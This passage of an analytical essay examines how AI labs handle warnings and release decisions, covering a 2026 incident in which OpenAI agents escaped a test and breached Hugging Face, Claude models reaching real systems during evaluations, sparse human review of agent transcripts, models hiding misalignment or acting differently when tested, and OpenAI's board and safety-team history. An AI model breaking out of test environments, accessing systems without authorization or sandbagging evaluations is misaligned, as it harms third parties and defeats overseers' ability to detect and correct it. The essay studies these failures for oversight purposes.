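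In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, gave a blunter explanation. Its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". This is compatible with the routines explanation, since organizations often overlook basics that their procedures do not require anyone to check. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the brief as finding that engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

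The panel was more worried that today's training could give agents goals nobody had assigned them and lead them to break safety rules deliberately and hide it. At OpenAI there were warnings, but they went to the wrong people. If an agent hid its activity well, there would be fewer warnings to pass on, so better communication between teams would help less.

### Reform after a visible failure

After the incident, OpenAI began writing rules for which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It now requires staff to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, in every training run and test that gives the model tools. The same overhaul introduced the rule that staff should pause work after a serious, unexplained alert. OpenAI also held back models and training runs. In August,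 several of the other reforms were still only planned.

These changes support Prediction 4, that procedures change sharply only after a visible failure. They alter who can stop something, which should count as a sharp change, and they address the particular mishap. The earlier events strengthen the case. The sighting in May and the alert in June led to no known reform, and the outage on July 5 led to repairs close to the symptom, where Cyert and March expected organizations to look first. Only the break-in at another company, which OpenAI could not have kept quiet, led to a general overhaul. However, OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra, so it might have adopted some of them that summer anyway.

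In a second case, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another organization's testing environment and gained unauthorized access to the working systems of real organizations. Anthropic already had the transcripts but had lacked a reason to search them for such incidents.

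Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed these incidents. If each one occupied a single transcript, a person reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 3 percent chance of finding any of them. A company has to search for such incidents deliberately, and Anthropic seems to have done so only after another company was embarrassed.

The timing fits Prediction 4 if a failure at a rival counts as a visible failure. But this wider version of the prediction would be very hard to refute, because some AI company has a public mishap every few months. The link here is specific enough to count as some evidence, because Anthropic looked for the same kind of event that OpenAI had just disclosed. However, a single search doesn't change who can stop a model or on what grounds, so it is better evidence of what a lab pays attention to than of how it reforms.

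Rational choice predicts the same timing, because a search takes money and staff time and became more worthwhile once OpenAI had shown there might be something to find. But the labs already had some reason to suspect a problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR asked companies to log such cases systematically and submit the worst to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A log would give staff somewhere to record a strange observation before anyone knew whether it was important.

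Other companies made similar discoveries that summer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta and Anthropic both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, observes that labs moved quickly to lock things down but argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. This pattern is consistent with organizations repairing the failure they have just seen.

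### Models that nobody releases

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face never went through a release decision, because OpenAI never meant to release it. A release has a date and an audience, so a company can require tests and signatures beforehand, but internal deployment usually begins gradually. Researchers save a version of a model partway through training, test it, let colleagues use it for code, and later leave thousands of copies working overnight. None of these steps feels like a launch, and each resembles what the team did with the previous model, which is the situation Prediction 2 describes.

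OpenAI's framework covers internal agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones, but someone first has to recognize the advance. Testing makes this harder, because staff run dangerous-capability tests before they know what a model can do or which safeguards it needs. For ExploitGym, OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure the models' full abilities, so a test meant to make releases safer ran capable models with fewer safeguards than customers' models have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software controls used in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

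*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, traces all of the year's first real-world losses of control over AI agents to internal deployment. It describes these incidents as serious but containable. It also shows how few warnings people now see. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the work done by OpenAI's internal coding agents.

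These percentages do not prove that oversight is poor, since most of what the agents do is presumably routine and a good filter could pick the right 50 transcripts. But a warning may now have to pass through several AI systems before it reaches even a junior employee, let alone someone who can stop a run. Outsiders also cannot easily compare the companies, because each one chooses what to report and how to measure it.

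Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and they propose that labs record the earlier ones, including which incidents staff classed as minor. The advice on June 27 to let the test continue was a decision of this kind. Public authorities may also miss what happens before a release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work.

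### Would a lab's own assessment reveal the danger?

Labs also test their models for misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that these tests are reliable. Models are getting better at hiding misalignment, and they increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

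If a misaligned model can pass a test, a good result gives little reassurance. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment is reassuring 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high. A reassuring result then lowers the chance of high risk only to about 16 percent. Executives cannot learn much from an assessment that would probably look the same either way, however carefully they read it.

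AI agents also do some of the assessing. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these agents generate data and environments for testing other models, then summarize, filter and analyze the findings. Frontier labs have reported that staff may rely on a model for work that affects the integrity of an evaluation. A warning could therefore be lost from an assessment before any executive reads it.

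## Did disputes among leaders shape what OpenAI released?

An executive who receives a clear warning still has to act on it among colleagues who may disagree or distrust one another. OpenAI's leaders testified to years of such distrust in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business that enriched them.

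On May 18, a nine-member jury unanimously found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury never reached the case's central questions. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, let alone whether Altman had lied to his board or whether a model had skipped a safety review. The trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and his lawyers said they would appeal.

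Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Musk owns a rival company, xAI, and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a competing startup. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board in the dispute they described. Shivon Zilis, another former director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, also runs a competitor, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He had reasons to favor either side, so his confirmation that he wrote a memo very damaging to Altman is more telling.

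Messages and memos from the time are less tidy than what people remembered in court more than two years later, but they are better evidence. Press accounts of the trial often treat as one event three episodes that involved different models and complaints.

### ChatGPT and the uninformed board

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner, then a director, testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", but the launch helped convince her that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him. She had made the same general complaint two years before the trial, when Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied outright.

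Zilis remembered a stronger reaction, saying that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about such a big event happening without any communication. She cannot have meant this literally, since Altman was on the board. She said it was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. McCauley complained more broadly of Altman's resistance to oversight. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that Altman disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest.

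The directors complained that they hadn't been told about ChatGPT's launch. The model itself posed little new danger, because it was a version of GPT-3.5 and software developers could already use similar models from OpenAI. The difference was the size of the audience, which nobody at the company seems to have foreseen. No known rule required Altman to tell the board about a launch. A release counts as risky here if the lab's own rules, tests or responsible staff gave reason to delay it, and ChatGPT's release probably doesn't meet that standard.

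The quarrel also came after the launch, so it could not have shaped the release. Toner's remark about what she had come to expect suggests a habit of not telling the board, which fits the routines explanation. Some evidence also supports the rational choice explanation. In a document dated September 30, 2022, two months before the launch, Murati wrote that OpenAI's top goal was $100 million in revenue. She described Altman's position as "it didn't matter how we got to this number". However, those words are her paraphrase, and ChatGPT was free at launch.

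The directors could dismiss the chief executive but had no formal role in the launch procedure. If approval rights and deadlines matter more than evidence (Prediction 6), the directors should have had no influence over the launch, and they had none. This is weak support for the prediction, because no director has said they would have tried to stop the launch.

### GPT-4 in India

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, Microsoft tested a version of it in India. The Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran jointly to approve such uses, had not yet reviewed it.

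*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article, seems to merge this test, which Microsoft ran in India, with a later dispute over something Altman told a colleague about GPT-4 Turbo. It reports McCauley testifying that Altman wrongly said GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, needed no review "before its launch in India". The article separately mentions complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without the review.

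The sworn evidence about India is the thinnest of the three. Musk's lawyer put the complaint to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert on nonprofits, who replied that it is "a big problem" if a chief executive withholds such information. But Schizer had no knowledge of the events and was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove them. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 for his work on the case. His answer helps establish what a nonprofit's board should expect of its chief executive, but not whether Altman knew about the test in advance.

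GPT-4 was far more capable than any model the public could then use, and OpenAI spent six months testing it before release, so an early version probably had weaker safeguards. But a limited test reaches far fewer people than a full release, and Microsoft could end it at any time, so the risk was probably modest. The test is still the clearest of the three cases of a risky release, because the companies' own rule required an approval that nobody had given.

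A review might not have caught much. Toner said that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests they were careless at first. She also compared building these models to alchemy, because nobody had a settled way to test whether one was safe.

This episode counts against a simple version of Prediction 6. The safety board had the right to approve the model, but Microsoft used it without that approval. One possible reason is that search companies routinely test small changes on some of their users, so Microsoft's staff may not have thought of this test as a deployment. Or someone may have remembered the rule and decided not to ask. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know whether anyone at Microsoft mentioned the safety board before the test began.

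### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' opinion

The third episode was a dispute over whether a model had to go before the safety board. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. According to AI Directory, a website that summarized the court reporting, Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and Murati sent the model through the safety board anyway.

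Sutskever described the same incident in his 2023 memo for the independent directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". At Sutskever's October 2025 deposition, OpenAI's lawyer called the incident "the Turbo matter". McCauley also named GPT-4 Turbo.

These accounts conflict on whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. If Murati did send it to the safety board, the lawyer was wrong. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or even whether Altman had been for or against it. He had thought he knew when he wrote the memo, but his information was secondhand.

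The three accounts that accuse Altman of misreporting the lawyers' view all seem to come from Murati. She told Sutskever, who believed her and did not check with Kwon, and Sutskever's memo went to McCauley. If one independent report would triple the odds that the accusation is true, three would multiply them by 27, but three reports that repeat one witness multiply them only by 3. Murati is a better witness than most because she checked with Kwon, whose opinion was in question. Her check shows that Kwon's account differed from Altman's, but not whether Altman lied, misunderstood a conversation or heard an earlier version of the legal advice. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so", according to DW.

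GPT-4 Turbo itself was probably the least worrying part of the episode, since it was a faster and cheaper version of a model that the public had been using for months. A lawyer may well have thought a new review unnecessary. Schizer, whom Musk was paying, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He has a point, because a chief executive who can exempt a harmless model from review by misquoting the lawyers can also exempt a dangerous one.

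Bargaining explains this episode better than it explains the other two. Murati and Altman disagreed about whether the model had to enter the action channel at all, not about a test result. Altman's version would have kept the safety board out, and Murati brought it in by asking a question he may not have expected her to ask, which fits Prediction 6. OpenAI still released the model that autumn, and nothing suggests that the review delayed or altered it.

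Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", so it would be a mistake to count her as someone who tried to stop a dangerous model. In her 2022 document, she complained at length about constant panic, shifting priorities, and a chief executive who told others about problems before he told her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her concern that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Such disorder can still make releases less safe, because a review depends on people believing what they hear about it.

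### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He did not call this planning, because removing Altman was not feasible until 2023. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Then several directors, including Zilis, left in quick succession for different reasons. That left six directors, including Altman and Brockman, so four votes were enough to remove Altman, though they would not have been with eight directors.

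This is good evidence for Prediction 7, that an organization reverses course when its people or their powers change, not when the same people change their minds. Sutskever had held the same opinion for a year, but the number of votes had changed, on dates an outsider can check.

The directors did not act over any one release. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In 2024 she had also rejected speculation that some technical advance had frightened them. The three episodes were at most examples in a larger case against Altman, which Sutskever set out in a 52-page memo. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, in a form that would disappear after they read it. He did this because he thought Altman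 would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

The table lists the main events, based partly on Sutskever's deposition and partly on the messages and documents that Field (2026) describes in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever sign a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. |
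| Friday 17 | OpenAI announces that Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board. |
| Saturday 18 or Sunday 19 | The directors discuss a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run OpenAI. Anthropic sees practical obstacles, and the talks end almost at once. |
| Sunday 19 to Monday 20 | The directors restate their decision and pick Emmett Shear, an outsider, to replace Murati. She and Altman exchange 78 text messages in 14 hours. |
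| Monday 20 | Sutskever has signed a staff letter demanding Altman's return. Murati's name is first on it, and more than 750 employees eventually sign. |
| Wednesday 22 | Altman is back as chief executive. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo keeps his seat. |

### Why the board's authority failed

The board had removed Altman and Brockman as directors, so even after Sutskever changed sides, three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman's return. They gave way despite this majority because they could not force OpenAI's employees to keep working there.

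Microsoft did the most to make a mass resignation from OpenAI possible. It had invested $13 billion in the company between 2019 and 2023 and supplied much of its computing power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Altman and offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. Before the offer, employees who resigned in protest risked losing their salary and their team. Afterward, the whole team could move together, and anyone who stayed might be left in an empty company. Each person's best choice then depended on what the others seemed likely to do, which employees could judge from the signatures on a public letter.

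Microsoft gave Altman outside backing, which Bendor and Hammond saw as a source of bargaining power. The directors had no ally who could match it, though they briefly looked to Anthropic for one. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Competition also strengthened the case for a quick settlement. Murati urged Nadella to show support publicly so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk).

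The directors made their position worse. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that they refused to tell him what he had been less than candid about, and that he called the plan "a terrible way to execute it". They gave the staff no more detail than they gave him, while McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He later judged that the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and he knew of no effort to interview the people his memo named as witnesses.

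A fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff, but the lack of one doesn't explain Murati's conduct, because she had supplied much of the evidence and knew the board's reasons. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would stay on as interim chief executive. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to her texts with Altman, Murati had even rehired him, using the office the directors had given her to undo their decision.

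Murati's own explanation was that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both accounts can be true, since she could have thought Altman was a bad manager and still preferred his return to the company's collapse. Her texts are harder to reconcile with Toner's description of her as waiting passively. Early on Monday morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign".

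The directors' last source of bargaining power was their willingness to let OpenAI fail. Executives told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent with the mission. If all four directors had believed this and acted on it, the staff's threat would have lost much of its force. But Sutskever did not believe it, and he testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

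The contest therefore counts against Prediction 6 if "approval rights" means formal rights, because the directors held the highest formal power in the company and lost within a week to people who had no vote. Allison's broader idea of power, which includes outside backing, fits these events much better but is also much harder to refute.

Altman's return supports Prediction 7 less clearly than his dismissal does. Toner and McCauley are not known to have changed their minds, and they left, as the prediction would suggest. But Sutskever reversed himself within days while holding the same posts. The old board also agreed to the settlement that replaced it, so the change in membership was part of the reversal and not simply its cause. The number of employees ready to leave had changed first. That shifted effective power, but it was not the kind of change in appointments or voting rights that makes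 Prediction 7 testable.

### Whose position followed their job?

Prediction 5, that people's positions on a release follow their jobs, fits this case poorly. Rosie Campbell was a safety researcher at OpenAI, and someone who knew only that would probably have guessed that she would side with the directors. She thought the company had become less focused on research and more on products, but she still signed the letter for Altman's return. She told the jury she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to safety.

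More than 750 people signed the letter, but their signatures do not necessarily show confidence in Altman. Campbell signed because she opposed the most likely alternative. Murati's reason was much the same, and Sutskever's certainly was. Nobody knows how many others signed for similar reasons.

People's jobs predicted their complaints. The directors, who were responsible for oversight, complained that nobody kept them informed. Murati, who had to run large teams, complained of chaos and of people going around her. Campbell complained that the company no longer valued her kind of research. Schub found the same pattern among presidents' advisers. The comparison is limited because these people were taking sides over a chief executive, not the release of a model. GPT-4 Turbo is the one release they are known to have argued about, and it is hard to say which side Murati's job as chief technology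 officer should have led her to take.

### What changed for later releases

The new directors worried Campbell, who testified that they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Zilis was more concerned that the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate the dismissal had not told the public what really happened. By the time of the trial, according to Local News Matters, the boards of the nonprofit and the business it oversees were identical except for one person, so one was unlikely to overrule the other.

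The old board would not necessarily have stopped a later release. The earlier directors might have objected to the rushed testing of GPT-4o in May 2024 if they had heard about it in time. But they were in office when ChatGPT was released and learned of it from Twitter, and nobody has shown that they delayed any model. Their departure probably removed less of a check on releases than their formal powers would suggest.

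The effect on employees may have been larger, though it is harder to document. Employees who later considered taking a complaint about the chief executive to the board knew that four directors had acted on such complaints and that three of them had lost their seats within the week.

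## Does the standing of safety teams affect what is released?

Employees who worry about a model are more likely to take their concerns to a safety team than to the board. Whether that helps depends on the team's standing in the company. Standing can be reduced to five things an outsider could in principle check: the team's staff, its computing power, who its head reports to, whether it has a seat when the company decides on a release, and whether it can veto one. Staff and computing power affect how much the team can find out about a model, and the other three affect whether anyone has to act on its findings.

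If approval rights matter more than evidence (Prediction 6), a ten-person team with a veto should influence releases more than a hundred-person team with no part in approving them. OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams often enough to provide some evidence to test this.

### OpenAI's teams

| Team | Led by | What is known about its standing | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | A promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but no known role in approving releases | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
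| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Advice on policy, with no known veto | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | Seven employees, who promoted the company's stated mission | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Three heads in under three years | Tests for dangerous capabilities, which the launch procedure requires | OpenAI divided its work by subject in July 2026 but denies disbanding it |

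In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its existing computing power to its Superalignment team for work on controlling AI far more capable than people. The company hoped to solve the problem within four years (Fortune, 2024). According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

These percentages may not be shares of the same total. The pledge covered the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the company has added more since. If its capacity had tripled, for example, the promised fifth would have been about 7 percent of the new total. OpenAI could also have intended to provide most of it in later years. Even so, 1 or 2 percent is far below what most people would have understood the promise to mean.

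Leike resigned in May 2024, a couple of days after Sutskever. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team and said it was integrating the staff more deeply into its other research.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o that same week, after the rushed tests that its staff complained about. The two events involved different teams. The Preparedness team had to rush the tests, while Superalignment studied how to control systems that did not yet exist. More computing power might have helped Superalignment make later models safer, but it would not have given anyone more time to test GPT-4o.

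More people left that summer. A former researcher estimates in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had gone by August. Brundage left in October. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he expected to have more impact outside the company, where he could publish more freely, and wrote that OpenAI had offered to support his work. OpenAI distributed his team among other groups. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left soon afterward because she thought she could now do more for safety elsewhere.

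OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had less to do with releases than its name suggests. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the goal of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that when the team was disbanded, Achiam became "chief futurist" and the other staff moved to different teams. Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026.

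### Who runs the preparedness tests?

Of these four teams, only Preparedness had a regular part in launches, so changes there should affect releases most. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023. OpenAI moved him to another research job the following summer (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became what he called "an intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

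OpenAI seems to have had no head of preparedness for most of the next year. In December 2025 it advertised the job, which was to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). In February it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", and Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot of work to do and not much time (The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

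He held the job for about five months, then moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves after OpenAI divided the team's work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it still has strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The company and its critics therefore agree on what changed but disagree about whether to call it disbanding a team.

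Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems, left in the same month, and his teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, a vice president and the head of alignment. Jain at first served under her as interim head of safety systems, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI had moved safety back into research, so the people who assess the models now work in the same part of the company as the people who build them.

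There is a reasonable argument for spreading safety work across teams in this way. Colleagues may file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and that team may know less about a model than the engineers who trained it. A biologist who works beside those engineers may notice a problem months before a formal review. But the Hugging Face break-in, only weeks earlier, had exposed the risk of dividing responsibility, because no single team was responsible for the agents' behavior. Specialists in separate teams will probably find more problems within their own subjects but miss more of those that no one specialty covers.

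OpenAI described the change as streamlining. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to give up "side quests". Rational choice can also explain the timing, since a company about to sell shares has reason to cut work that does not obviously earn money.

### The other labs

Anthropic gives a safety role more formal power than OpenAI does, because its Responsible Scaling Officer takes part in the release decision. Even so, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Anthropic has also gained safety staff from OpenAI. Leike now works there, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, moved there in August 2024.

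Outsiders know little about the staff or computing power of Google DeepMind's safety teams. Alex Turner, one of the company's safety researchers, resigned publicly in July 2026, but he did so over its AI contract with the Pentagon, so outsiders can learn very little from his departure about how the company tests models.

### How ethics staff win arguments before a launch

Researchers have interviewed people elsewhere in the technology industry who do similar work, mostly on unfairness and other harms of ordinary products. These interviews are better evidence of daily work than resignation letters because they include people who stayed.

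Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, interviewed about two dozen employees working on AI ethics and found three main obstacles to their work. Product teams planned around launches, so a concern that might delay one was unwelcome. Companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical harms are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganizations also meant that ethics staff lost the contacts and knowledge they needed to persuade others. Employees who raised a problem anyway took a personal risk.

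The finding about reorganizations is the most relevant to OpenAI. A team without a veto has to rely on persuasion, and people are easier to persuade if they already know and trust the speaker. If safety researchers get new managers and colleagues every six months, the company may listen to them less, even if it employs just as many. The Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated OpenAI's staff.

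For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations. Many described companies that did not count responsible AI work when assessing performance and that acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press. This agrees with Prediction 4, that procedures change sharply only after a visible failure.

Ethics staff do win sometimes, and a third study suggests how. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. Fairness work at these companies often depended on individual advocates. The practitioners thought a checklist could help an advocate raise concerns as part of a required step, rather than as a difficult colleague with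 a personal worry.

Routines and bargaining are hard to separate. A procedure can give power to people who otherwise have little, but only if someone has already won the argument about what the procedure includes.

All three studies rely on employees' accounts of their own work. None followed a set of launches to count how many changed after an objection, and people who lost an argument may remember it better than people who won. The products were also less dangerous than a frontier model, so a frontier lab may take a similar objection more seriously.

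### Did any release depend on a team's standing?

The two best-documented cases suggest that a safety team's standing does not strongly affect OpenAI's release decisions, because OpenAI was more cautious when its safety teams were weaker. In May 2024, OpenAI kept the launch date for GPT-4o despite complaints about the tests, even though the Preparedness team still had its founding head and a newly published framework. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra when it had just lost its head of safety systems and divided up the Preparedness team.

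Two cases can't settle whether a safety team's standing affects what is released, and these two also differ in other ways. Going by public reports, the tests of Astra gave OpenAI much more reason for alarm than those of GPT-4o. Astra also came just after a very public failure. The comparison still suggests that a lab can show restraint without a strong safety team, at least when the evidence is alarming enough and the company is already embarrassed.

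A team may also influence releases after it has lost its standing. David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which defines the Critical level. If that definition slowed Astra, safety staff influenced the decision by getting the threshold into the rules more than a year before. Their influence would have come through a procedure, as it did with the fairness checklist.

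The remaining evidence links safety teams' standing to complaints. Leike complained about priorities and computing power, and the testers of GPT-4o complained about the time they were given. No public record shows that OpenAI changed, or failed to change, a release because a safety team had gained or lost people, computing power or a reporting line. Showing this would require records of the same team objecting to similar models before and after a reorganization, and labs do not publish objections.

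### Who left in 2026, and who stayed?

Several researchers took public positions in the autumn of 2026, which allows a rough test of Prediction 5, that people's positions follow their jobs. Jacob Coxon is the hardest case for this prediction. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities, so the prediction implies that he would defend rapid progress. Instead, he resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He had also worked at OpenAI, and he thought both companies were behaving irresponsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he gave up his equity to leave, and that the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and the pressure to win finally made him quit.

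Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its alignment methods, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount), and he kept his job.

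Robinson left OpenAI in early October after three and a half years, during which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" it was not taking the care he thought necessary. He said AI companies should copy the layers of backup and slow planning used at nuclear power plants (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

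A few days later, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who works outside the frontier labs, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Hubinger and Robinson both worked on safety and were alarmed, but one stayed and the other left. Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, was at least as alarmed as either. Their jobs were therefore a poor guide to their conclusions, but a better guide to what they noticed, at least for the two safety staff. Robinson, who wrote launch reports, complained about the pace of launches, and Hubinger, who looks for flaws in alignment methods, pointed to the lack of a method.

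This is a weak test, though. Pretraining researchers who are happy with the pace of progress do not make the news, so Coxon may be a rare exception. Leaving a company is also different from opposing a release, and Robinson is not known to have tried to stop any of his 12 launches.

Robinson's explanation is also unusual for someone who resigned in protest. He praised his colleagues and did not describe a struggle with his bosses. He blamed OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Robinson had watched this routine for years, and his account is close to the routines explanation.

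Records of political donations cover more people, although they concern regulation rather than releases. Mission Local examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $50 million to two political networks, one of which opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supported AI safety laws. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to the same side as his employees.

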